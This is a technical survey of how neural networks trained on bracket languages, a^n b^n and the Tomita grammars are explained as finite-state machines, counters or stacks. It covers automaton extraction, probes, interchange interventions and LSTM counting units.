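# Finite-state machines, counters and stacks as explanations of networks trained on brackets and counting

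## Bracket languages, automata and how a network mechanism is tested

Automata theory sorts formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Some languages need only a fixed set of states, while others need a counter or a stack. Neural networks can learn many of these languages from examples, and researchers have used the machines as hypotheses about what the networks compute. A network that handles balanced brackets may work like a finite-state machine, a counter or a stack. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

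Experiments of this kind date back to at least 1989, according to *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024). Brackets are especially important in them because of a 1959 theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, which shows that any context-free language (roughly, any language with a grammar of nested phrases) can be built from a language of balanced brackets. Brackets also suit interpretability research, which tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. A short program can generate the strings, compute the right answer for each, and list what a counter or a stack would hold at every position.

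### The languages

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A recogniser is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Four families of languages recur in the experiments.

| Language | Strings that belong | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | some number of a's, then the same number of b's | `aabb` | `abab` |
| Dyck-k | correctly nested brackets of k types, to any depth | `([])` in Dyck-2 | `([)]` |
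| Dyck-(k,m) | Dyck-k strings with never more than m brackets open at once | `([()])` in Dyck-(2,3) | `([([])])` |
| Shuffle-k | k single-type bracket strings, interleaved in any way | `([)]` in Shuffle-2 | `])[(` |

The Shuffle-2 pair comes from *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025). The name Dyck-(k,m) comes from *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). Hewitt and colleagues wanted a language closer to human ones, where clauses are rarely nested more than three deep. In some other papers, Dyck-2 means a single bracket type nested at most two deep, which Hewitt and colleagues would write as Dyck-(1,2).

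Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets read so far. Over the string `([()])` it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. After `([` the stack top is `[`, so the only closing bracket that Dyck-2 allows next is `]`. Shuffle-2 allows either closing bracket there, because each type has to balance only by itself. Every Dyck-2 string is therefore also a Shuffle-2 string, but `([)]` is in Shuffle-2 and not in Dyck-2. Dyck-1 and Shuffle-1 are the same language. If a is written as an opening bracket and b as a closing bracket, a^n b^n is the set of Dyck-1 strings in which depth never rises again after it starts to fall.

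### Three machines on one string

A finite-state machine has a finite list of states, a start state, some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Its only memory is its current state, so it cannot recognize a^n b^n. If a machine has q states, two of the q + 1 prefixes with 0, 1, ..., q a's must lead to the same state, say those with i and j a's. Reading i b's from that state gives the same result for both prefixes, so the machine either rejects a^i b^i, which belongs to the language, or accepts a^j b^i, which does not.

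A counter machine is a finite-state machine with one or more integer counters. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) uses a definition in which the machine takes one step per symbol. The symbol, the current state and whether each counter is zero determine the next state and the counter update, which adds a constant, subtracts one, or resets the counter to zero. For example, a machine can recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's by adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b. On `aabb` the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On `aaba` it goes 1, 2, 1, and the final a then sends the machine into a rejecting state, because no a may follow a b. The finite states are needed to enforce this order, because a counter alone would also accept `abab`.

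A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a last-in, first-out store. When it reads an opening bracket, it pushes it onto the stack. When it reads a closing bracket, it pops the top of the stack if the types match and rejects the string if they don't. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end of the string. The table below shows how all three machines process `([])`. The finite-state machine is one for Dyck-(2,2), and the letters naming its states are arbitrary.

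| Symbol read | Finite-state machine | Depth counter | Stack, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0 | empty |
| `(` | B | 1 | `(` |
| `[` | C | 2 | `( [` |
| `]` | B | 1 | `(` |
| `)` | A | 0 | empty |

All three machines accept that string, but only the depth counter accepts `([)]`, which Dyck-2 excludes. Its count again goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and it checks only that the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The pushdown automaton rejects the string because it reads `)` while `[` is on top of the stack. The finite-state machine also rejects it, because its table sends state C to a reject state on `)`.

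Adding a second counter does not solve this problem. With one counter per bracket type, the prefixes `([` and `[(` both leave the counts at 1 and 1, yet Dyck-2 requires `]` as the next closing bracket after `([` and `)` after `[(`. Any fixed number of counters fails on long enough inputs. A run of n opening brackets of two types can leave 2^n different stack contents, each with its own correct sequence of closing brackets. If each symbol can change the counters only by a bounded amount, the number of configurations the machine can reach grows only as a power of n. For large enough n, two stack contents therefore share a configuration, and the machine must make an error on one of them. This argument depends on the restriction to one step per symbol, since, as Merrill notes, two counters with unlimited computing time can do anything a general computer can.

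### What a depth limit changes

If no more than m brackets can be open at once, the stack has only finitely many possible contents, and a finite-state machine can devote one state to each. At depth d there are k^d contents, one for every sequence of d bracket types, so the total is

1 + k + k^2 + ... + k^m.

No two of these states can merge, because each stack content must be closed by a different sequence of brackets. Dyck-(2,3) has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, and Dyck-(20,10), with twenty bracket types nested up to ten deep, has about 1.08 × 10^13. A complete machine also needs a reject state. Hewitt and colleagues give the total as k^(m+1) − 1, which is exact only for k = 2, but their count of over 34 billion for 128 types and depth 5 agrees with the sum 1 + k + … + k^m.

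A table with ten trillion rows and a ten-slot stack thus describe the same language but organise memory differently. In the table, the states are unrelated to one another, whereas the stack builds each state from ten slots that each hold one of twenty symbols or nothing, which takes only 44 bits. A claim that a network "uses a stack" on a depth-limited language has to be about this internal organisation, because no set of input strings could show that the network uses the table instead.

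Counter machines and pushdown automata also have finite states, so each of the three classes contains a machine that handles Dyck-(2,3) correctly. Training strings have a maximum depth even when the language does not. A balanced string of 40 symbols never has more than 20 brackets open, so for a single bracket type, a counter, a stack and a finite-state machine with 21 states give identical answers on every balanced string up to that length. Perfect training accuracy therefore cannot show which one the network resembles. Butoi and colleagues make the general point that any finite training set can be extrapolated to longer strings in infinitely many valid ways.

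A recurrent network on a digital computer is technically a finite-state machine, because d units of p bits each can take at most 2^(dp) joint values. The claim that such a network counts can therefore apply only to a limited range of depths. It means that, over the depths tested, the network's states are ordered like the integers and each bracket moves it one step along that order.

### Networks and training tasks

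A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current symbol, h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t). A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also keeps a second vector, the cell state. Learned gates let the network add to and subtract from the cell state, which makes it the natural place to look for a counter. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a related design without a separate cell state. All of these networks can retain information about earlier symbols only through the vectors they carry from one step to the next.

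Transformers have no such bottleneck, because they hold one vector for every position in the string and update all of them layer by layer. In transformers that predict the next symbol, attention at position t computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions up to t, using positive weights that add up to one. If nearly all the weight falls on the position of the stack top, the average is almost exactly the information that a pushdown automaton would read there. Researchers call this stack-like attention.

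Experimenters mostly train these networks on one of two tasks. The first is to classify whole strings as inside or outside the language. This matches the theory, which is about recognisers, but it gives only one bit of feedback per string and needs good counterexamples. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced and are too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues made half of their candidate counterexamples by taking a valid string and inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols.

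The other common task is to predict, after every prefix u, the set of symbols that could legally follow. A symbol a is in this set if some continuation v makes u·a·v a string of the language, and the end-of-string mark is in it if u is already a complete string. After `([` the set for Dyck-2 is `(`, `[` and `]`. For Dyck-(2,2) it is only `]`, and for Shuffle-2 it is all four brackets. The network gets feedback at every position, and the correct sets give it some information about strings outside its training data. In the closely related task of language modelling, the network assigns probabilities to the next symbol, and the experimenter trains it on the symbol that came next. Hewitt and colleagues count a symbol as allowed if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

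Published accuracies depend on whether a paper scores each position separately or counts a string as correct only when every position is right. If errors are independent, a network that is right at 99 per cent of positions gets about 60 per cent of 50-symbol strings entirely right.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

The evidence that a network works like a given machine comes in three grades, and they differ in what they can exclude.

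Behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence. The experimenter tests the network on strings longer than any in training, and success is called length generalization. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(2,3) strings of at most 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, about half of which belonged to the language. Simple recurrent networks averaged 95 per cent accuracy, LSTMs 91 per cent and transformers 70 per cent. In a second set of runs, which used validation strings of up to 80 symbols, the best recurrent network scored 100 per cent and the best transformer 82 per cent. This is good evidence that the recurrent network had found a general rule, but not that it used a stack rather than a 15-state machine, because the longer strings were nested no more deeply.

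Deeper strings provide a stronger test. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) tested networks on Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6 strings that were both longer and deeper than the training strings. The LSTMs reached almost perfect median accuracy, while the GRUs fell to 93.12 and 85.14 per cent respectively. A finite-state machine with one state for each combination of depths seen in training would have no states for the new depths, so the LSTM result is evidence against that explanation, at least over the range tested.

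Another way to test whether a network has memorised a table is to present new stack contents at familiar depths. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs as language models on Dyck-(k,m), with strings of up to 84 symbols for depth 3 and 180 for depth 5, and tested them on strings up to twice as long. With 128 bracket types, only 31 per cent of the stack contents in the test strings had occurred in training, and the training data had covered about 0.03 per cent of all possible contents. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.3 per cent, which is impossible for depth 5 because twenty million training symbols could not include a hundred million different contents.) The LSTMs still predicted closing brackets with an error below 10^-4. This rules out a table learned row by row but does not show how the LSTMs stored the brackets. Hewitt and colleagues only "speculate" about stack-like operations.

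A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen variable from the activations of an already trained network. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, describes a typical probe for Shuffle-k, a linear classifier that takes the 64 numbers of a transformer's hidden state at one position and predicts the current depth of one bracket type. (Singh speaks of k "stacks", but each is a single number and works as a counter.) Because a classifier can sometimes fit arbitrary labels, researchers also train a control probe on randomly scrambled depths and judge the result by selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies. Singh reports selectivities that Tiwari and colleagues obtained, from 48.8 percentage points for a single bracket type to 85.8 for one of the types in Shuffle-6.

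High selectivity means that a linear map can extract depth, but it does not show whether the rest of the network uses it. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks on a task much like a^n b^n, in which the network receives between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and has to produce the same number of responses. In one LSTM with 20 hidden units, a graph showed a clear correlation between two units and the running count. When Grant and colleagues copied the values of both units from one run into another, the network behaved as though it had the new count in only 39.9 per cent of trials, and the errors followed no pattern. Relying on the correlation alone would have meant identifying the wrong two units as the counter.

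Copying those values was an intervention, a change to the network's activations or attention during a run. Interventions provide the strongest grade of evidence because they test whether the output depends on the variable. The crudest kind is removal. Singh, for instance, takes the main direction w that the probe relies on and removes some or all of it from the hidden state, using h' = h − α(w·h)w with α between 0 and 1. Singh also removes random directions for comparison. If accuracy falls only when w is removed, the output relied on something along that direction. But damage to the network can also lower accuracy, and the fall doesn't show whether the network reads that direction as a depth.

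### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention tests a sharper prediction than deletion does, because it replaces one value of the variable with another. Dyck-(1,2) is the language of balanced brackets of one type, nested at most two deep. Its automaton has one state for each depth (0, 1 and 2) and a reject state. If someone claims that a particular part D of a network's activations holds the depth, an interchange intervention can test the claim as follows.

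1. Run the network on a source string, `((`, and record the value of D. The automaton is at depth 2.
2. Run it on a base string, `()(`, where the automaton is at depth 1 and both `(` and `)` may come next.
3. Before the network produces its output for the base string, overwrite D with the recorded value and leave all other activations as they are.
4. Set the automaton's depth to 2 in the same way. Now only `)` may come next. The network passes if it stops predicting `(`.

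In Dyck-1 without the depth limit, this swap would have no visible effect at first, because both brackets are legal at depth 1 and at depth 2. The experimenter would have to feed in one more `)` and check that the network no longer allows the string to end.

The swap needs controls because a network that tracked only whether the position was odd or even might also respond to it. Depth is odd exactly when the number of symbols read is odd, so depths 1 and 2 never occur at the same position. Source strings of different lengths at depth 2, such as `((` and `()((`, should have the same effect, and a swap between two strings at depth 1, such as `(` and `()(`, should have none. It also matters that D is only part of the activations. The vectors a recurrent network carries forward determine all its later behaviour, so copying them whole would make the network continue as it would have after the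 source string, whatever mechanism it uses.

Causal abstraction is the general form of this test. N(b, s) is the network's output on base string b when D takes the value it had on source string s, and A(b, s) is the automaton's output after the corresponding change to its depth. The automaton is a causal abstraction of the network, under the stated pairing of D with depth, if N(b, s) = A(b, s) for all b and s, and likewise for every other variable in the automaton. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) has the formal version. Real networks rarely match the automaton on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the two agree. Causal scrubbing, a related method, swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the network still performs as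 well.

The method can distinguish programs that give the same output on every input, which no behavioural test can do. Grant and colleagues wrote three such programs for their counting task. The first keeps a single count that goes up with each item and down with each response. The second keeps two counts, both going up, and stops when they are equal. The third keeps no running count. At every step it goes back over the whole input, gives each item the value +1 and each response −1, and adds them up. The three programs have different variables that can be swapped. In recurrent networks that saw different symbols for items and responses, swaps of the single up-and-down count succeeded more often than swaps of the two separate counts, which favours the single-count program.

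Networks tend to spread a variable over many units, so Grant and colleagues did not swap individual units. They searched for a rotation of the hidden state that gathers the count into a few coordinates, swapped those coordinates, and rotated back. A weakness of this search is that a flexible enough map can fit more than one program. When the same symbol served for items and responses, rotations gave poor results for GRUs, so Grant and colleagues allowed a broader class of linear maps, which can stretch and skew the space. Accuracy then rose above 95 per cent for both the single-count and the two-count programs. Grant and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the single count equals the difference of the two counts, so a linear map can compose it from them. They did not conclude that these GRUs keep a single count in the way the others do. The broader maps did not fit every program.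 For one other program, accuracy reached 72.2 per cent in GRUs with distinct symbols and 89.4 per cent in GRUs with a shared one.

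## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

In the earliest research, researchers trained a recurrent network on a language, recorded its hidden states and tried to extract an automaton from them. An interchange intervention instead starts from an automaton that the experimenter wrote down in advance. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) traces the idea of extraction to a 1989 experiment by Cleeremans and colleagues, who concluded that clusters of hidden activations can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. Giles, Miller and colleagues then extracted complete automata in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992).

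The usual test languages were the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 from a 1982 paper by Tomita. The state counts below are for each language's smallest automaton and include a reject state where the language needs one.

| Grammar | Strings that belong | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1's | 2 |
| 2 | `10` repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1's has an odd run of 0's anywhere after it | 5 |
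| 4 | never three 0's in a row | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0's and an even number of 1's | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0's minus the number of 1's is divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0's, then 1's, then 0's, then 1's, where any block may be empty | 5 |

None of these is a bracket language. Grammar 6 comes closest, because membership depends on depth modulo 3 if 0 is read as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing bracket.

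### Partitioning the state space

The early experiments mostly used second-order networks, which compute each hidden unit from products of the old hidden state and the current input:

S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_jk W_ijk · S_j(t) · I_k(t) )

Here g maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and I_k is 1 if k is the current symbol and 0 otherwise. Each symbol therefore selects its own weight matrix, much as it would select a column in an automaton's transition table. One hidden unit is also the output, and the network accepts a string if that unit's value is above 0.5 at the end of the string.

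Omlin and Giles extract an automaton from a network with N hidden units as follows.

1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state and make it the start state. A cell is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5 there.
3. Feed in each symbol of the alphabet and note which cell the network enters. A new cell becomes a new state, and a cell already visited only gains a transition.
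4. Repeat step 3 from every new cell, always using the first hidden state that reached it, until no transition is missing.
5. Minimise the result by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

They illustrate this on Tomita grammar 4 with two hidden units and q = 3, which gives nine cells. The network starts in cell 1. A 1 leaves it there and a 0 takes it to cell 2. (The article's text swaps these two symbols, which would make the automaton accept `000`.) From cell 2, a second 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 leads to cell 4. The search ends after six cells. Minimisation merges cell 4 with cell 1 because after `01`, as at the start, the string can continue with two 0's but not three. Of the four remaining states, three record whether the string so far ends in no 0's, one 0 or two 0's, and the fourth is for rejection.

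The experimenter chooses q, so it matters whether different values give the same machine. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata from a network with four hidden units throughout its training on grammar 4. The number of states rose and then fell, and once the network had learned the grammar, the minimised automaton had four states for every q they tried. The result depended more on q for a random language whose smallest automaton has ten states. The correct automaton appeared at q = 2 in one network with ten hidden units, and at q = 2, 3 and 4 in one with six. Other values of q gave automata that all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the smallest automaton that kept recurring, and only then checked it against the program that had generated the language.

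Omlin and Giles tested a similar rule, which takes the smallest extracted automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly. They trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden units, on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state language. The average error rates were:

| Test strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| all strings up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
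| 1,000 random strings of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automata were therefore much more accurate than the networks they were extracted from. This helps if the aim is to learn the language, but it also means that the automaton describes the network wrongly on nearly all the strings that the network misclassifies. The automata were also more accurate only when the network had learned most of the language. With only 100 training strings, the networks and the smallest automata both misclassified about 38 per cent of the short strings.

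### Kolen's objection

The extraction procedure treats all the hidden states in a cell as one state. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that this ignores the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Two hidden states can lie very close together and fail that test. His example is a three-unit network that reads no input and outputs A or B according to the sign of one unit. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. Before step seven, the points all gave the same output at each step. At step seven, some fell on each side of the boundary between A and B, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region to which the network's dynamics confine them. Smaller cells would only delay the split. Someone who recorded only the cells would see one state with several successors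 and might conclude that a deterministic network was behaving at random.

In Kolen's second example, the kind of machine an observer finds depends on how the observer divides up the system's states. A point moves round a circle at constant speed, and at regular intervals the observer notes whether it is in the right half or the left half. The record consists of runs r^n l^m in which n and m differ by at most one. Taken over all speeds, these runs form a context-free language much like a^n b^n. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the runs come in threes and the language is no longer context-free, although the point moves as before.

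This second example weakens the extraction experiments less than it seems to. The unlimited run lengths come from pooling points that move at different speeds, and a point with one fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs. Also, the observer of a trained recogniser does not choose the outputs, because training fixes which hidden states count as accepting. The observer still chooses the cells, but minimisation removes any distinction between cells that has no effect on acceptance.

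The first example is a more serious problem, although Kolen did not show that trained networks behave this way. Some researchers responded by changing the network, so their results do not show what an ordinary recurrent network does. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth activation function with a step function, which allows only finitely many hidden states. Das and Mozer built in a clustering step that treats each hidden state as a noisy copy of a discrete state and tries to recover the original.

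Theoretical work addressed that question more directly. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) showed that a network that carries out a finite-state computation reliably despite small disturbances must keep separate regions of its hidden space for separate states. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen) proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog systems to the power of finite automata. A noisy network therefore cannot make lasting use of tiny differences like those in Kolen's first example. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) observed that networks can become true finite-state machines if training continues long enough, because their hidden states then settle onto attractors, to which nearby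 states return.

These results answer Kolen's objection for robust networks, but many of the early networks were not robust. Omlin and Giles attributed the higher error on long strings to internal states that become unstable as the string gets longer. Kolen did not object to extraction as an engineering method. The network's dynamics hardly matter if the aim is to obtain an automaton and discard the network.

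### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Fixed partitions also become impractical as networks grow. With 50 hidden units, even q = 2 gives 2^50 cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried Omlin and Giles's procedure on GRUs and LSTMs with 50 to 500 hidden units per layer. After 1,000 seconds the search was still incomplete, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

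Their own method uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* learns the smallest automaton for a regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language, and the experimenter answers it by running the string through the network. L* keeps the results in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state. On Tomita grammar 4, a correct network accepts `00` and rejects `000`, so the prefixes `0` and `00` differ in the column for the suffix `0` and lead to different states.

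An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is right and, if it is not, returns a counterexample. Nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second automaton, which they build by partitioning the network's hidden states, starting with a single cell. Suppose the prefixes `0` and `00` fall in the same cell although the L* automaton assigns them to different states. Because the L* automaton is minimal, some suffix separates the two states, in this case `0`. Weiss and colleagues therefore run `00` and `000` through the network. If its output differs from the L* automaton's on either string, that string is a counterexample and L* revises its automaton. If the outputs agree on both, the partition was too coarse, and a classifier splits the cell to separate the two hidden states. The first split is much finer,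 to prevent the search from ending too soon on a tiny automaton.

This partly answers Kolen's objection. Nobody has to choose q, and the method separates two hidden states when they lead to different outputs later, which is the criterion Kolen insisted on. But it can check only a finite number of continuations, and Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree with each other while the network differs from both.

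The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from GRUs in under two seconds each. It recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 further experiments on random languages with five or ten states.

Balanced parentheses were a harder case, because no finite-state machine recognises them at every depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings that mixed parentheses with the letters a to z. Each training set had about 44,700 strings, nested up to 11 deep, and both networks classified all of them correctly. During extraction, L* produced automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the automata reached depth 8 for both networks and agreed with them on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for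 the LSTM.

This series does not show that the networks were finite-state machines, because L* can only produce finite automata. A network with a perfect counter would also yield a deeper automaton after every counterexample, without end. The GRU was imperfect, however. It had classified the whole training set correctly, but the second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that it accepted, and the next automaton only resembled one for balanced parentheses. The LSTM extraction ran out of time without revealing such an error.

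Other networks with perfect test scores did worse. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted the invalid address `25.net`. Weiss and colleagues never obtained a usable automaton for this network. Another LSTM learned strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct automaton for that language after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted `aca11`, which is not in the language, so L* discarded the correct automaton. Its automaton had grown to 118 states when time ran out. Omlin and Giles's preference for small automata would have favoured the correct automaton, even though it describes the network less accurately.

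### Minimal states and merged states

L* defines its states by the network's outputs, so even a perfect match is behavioural evidence and leaves open whether the hidden states are arranged like the automaton's states. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this on about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. For each language, the researchers trained a recurrent network on strings that belonged to the language and strings that didn't, then trained a probe to predict the minimal automaton's state from the network's hidden state at the same position.

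The probes were not very accurate, especially on larger automata, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues therefore suspected that the networks represent a coarser version of the automaton. They merged whichever two automaton states gave the highest probe accuracy when treated as one, and repeated this until two states were left. Any merger makes the probe's task easier, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Theirs reached 90 per cent accuracy in fewer steps. They also checked whether the state decoded after a symbol was the one that the automaton's transition table gives for that symbol and the state decoded before it. A few mergers were enough for high accuracy here too.

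Many of the mergers were easy to interpret. In a language of simple email addresses, the probe confused two states that both read a run of letters from a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the first states to merge mostly represented the same position in the string.

The finding is puzzling, because for any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that had really merged the two states would misclassify a string with that continuation. Either the networks preserve a difference that the probes missed, or they make errors that seldom show up on the test strings. The counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues found make the second explanation plausible. A network that confuses the letters before the @ sign with those after it could well accept `25.net`. But the two groups studied different networks,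 and Michalenko and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so this connection is only a guess.

Later methods were designed to extract richer machines. A 2021 talk by Weiss lists several for weighted automata, which assign each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. It also lists one by Barbot and colleagues for visibly pushdown automata, in which the input symbol alone determines whether the machine pushes or pops. Balanced brackets fit this type exactly, so one small machine can cover every depth, whereas L* needed a new automaton for each.

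## Counters in recurrent networks trained on a^n b^n and single-type brackets

Extraction with L* cannot reveal a counter, so researchers who suspected that a network used one had to look for it in the activations. Most trained networks on a^n b^n or Dyck-1.

### Counting with fixed points

The earliest experiments used simple recurrent networks, which compute

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

The tanh function keeps every hidden unit between −1 and 1, so no unit can hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count* (1999), Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman described another way to count. While their network read a's, its hidden state contracted towards a fixed point, a state that reading another a would leave unchanged. While it read b's, the state expanded away from a different fixed point. This expansion undid the contraction after as many b's as there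 had been a's.

In a simplified version with a single number x, each a multiplies x by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and each b divides x by λ. If x starts at 1 and λ is 1/2, the string `aaabbb` gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1. The string can end when x is back at 1.

On short strings, this method gives the same answers as a discrete counter, but the two respond differently to an intervention. Subtracting 1/16 from x at depth 3 moves it from 1/8 to 1/16, the value for depth 4. The same subtraction at depth 1 moves x from 1/2 to 7/16, about a fifth of the way to depth 2. In a discrete counter, a given change shifts the count by the same amount at every depth.

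The method is also fragile, because the expansion on the b's magnifies errors. With λ = 1/2, an error of one millionth after 20 a's grows about a millionfold over the next 20 b's. With the same λ, 32-bit numbers can no longer separate neighbouring counts after about 23 a's if the fixed point lies at 0.5 and x starts half a unit away. A λ of 0.99 extends the range to about 1,100 a's, but neighbouring counts then never differ by more than 0.005. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* reports, in its review of earlier research, that most simple recurrent networks from this period could not generalise far beyond their training sets.

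### An LSTM unit as a counter

Gers and Schmidhuber obtained better results with LSTMs in *LSTM Recurrent Networks Learn Simple Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages* (2001). Their networks used the gates to learn two context-free languages and one context-sensitive language, which is beyond any pushdown automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, later explained how a single LSTM unit can count. Each unit has a cell value c_t and an output h_t:

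c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from the current symbol and the previous outputs. When f and i are close to 1, and g is close to +1 on an a and −1 on a b, each a adds about one to the cell and each b subtracts about one. The cell then holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. With f = 1 and i = 0 the cell keeps its value, and with both at 0 it resets to zero.

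All these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges. A gate is saturated when it is so close to an end that changes in its input hardly affect its output. Large weights are enough to saturate a gate, so training does not have to find precise values, which makes the counter fairly easy to learn and to keep stable.

The rest of the network can use the output h_t to test whether the counter is at zero but not to read how high it is, and a counter machine has the same restriction. If o is 1, h_t is 0 at a count of zero, 0.76 at a count of one, and almost 1 at higher counts. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) are the same number.

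A GRU has no such cell. Its update is

h_t = z_t h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) u_t

where z lies between 0 and 1 and u between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. The size of a step, (1 − z)(u − h), also depends on where the state already is. With z = 0.9 and u = 1, three a's take the state from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, because each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. This is again contraction towards a fixed point. If u then becomes −1, three b's take the state to 0.144, 0.030 and −0.073, so it overshoots zero. Weiss and colleagues mention a GRU that counts a's by dividing its state by a constant at each one. It could not reverse the division and would need a second counter for the b's.

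The formal result assumes that numbers have a fixed number of binary digits after the point but can be as large as necessary. Under this assumption, a GRU unit has only finitely many possible values, whereas an LSTM cell can hold any integer. On a real computer both are finite, but the LSTM's range is much larger, because adding one to a 32-bit floating-point number is exact up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. An LSTM that ties its gates together, with i = 1 − f, can no longer count in one unit. A simple recurrent network can count with two units, one for each direction, if it replaces tanh with the unbounded function max(0, x), but such networks are known to be hard to train.

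### Where trained networks fail

To see whether training produces this counter, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to accept or reject whole strings. They stopped training each network when it classified every string in a development set correctly, then looked for the string lengths at which it failed.

| Language | Longest training strings | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
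| a^n b^n | n = 100 | correct up to n = 256, then rejects a^n b^n and accepts a^n b^(n+1) | accepts a^n b^(n+1) above n = 38, and rejects a^n b^n above n = 198 |
| a^n b^n c^n | n = 50 | correct up to n = 100, and rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 120 | accepts a^9 b^10 c^12, and rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 63 |

The GRU made errors well inside its training range despite its perfect development score. Weiss and colleagues drew the number of a's and the number of b's in each counterexample independently, so the two seldom differed by only one, and a rough count was probably enough for a perfect score.

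Plots of the activations showed an obvious counting unit in the LSTM's cell state on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, although the network misclassified the string. On a^100 b^100 c^100, two units served as counters. This is the standard solution for that language, in which one counter can, for example, compare the a's with the b's while another compares the b's with the c's. The GRU's activations were much harder to interpret. Some units may have counted within a limited range, but they became erratic towards the end of the long string.

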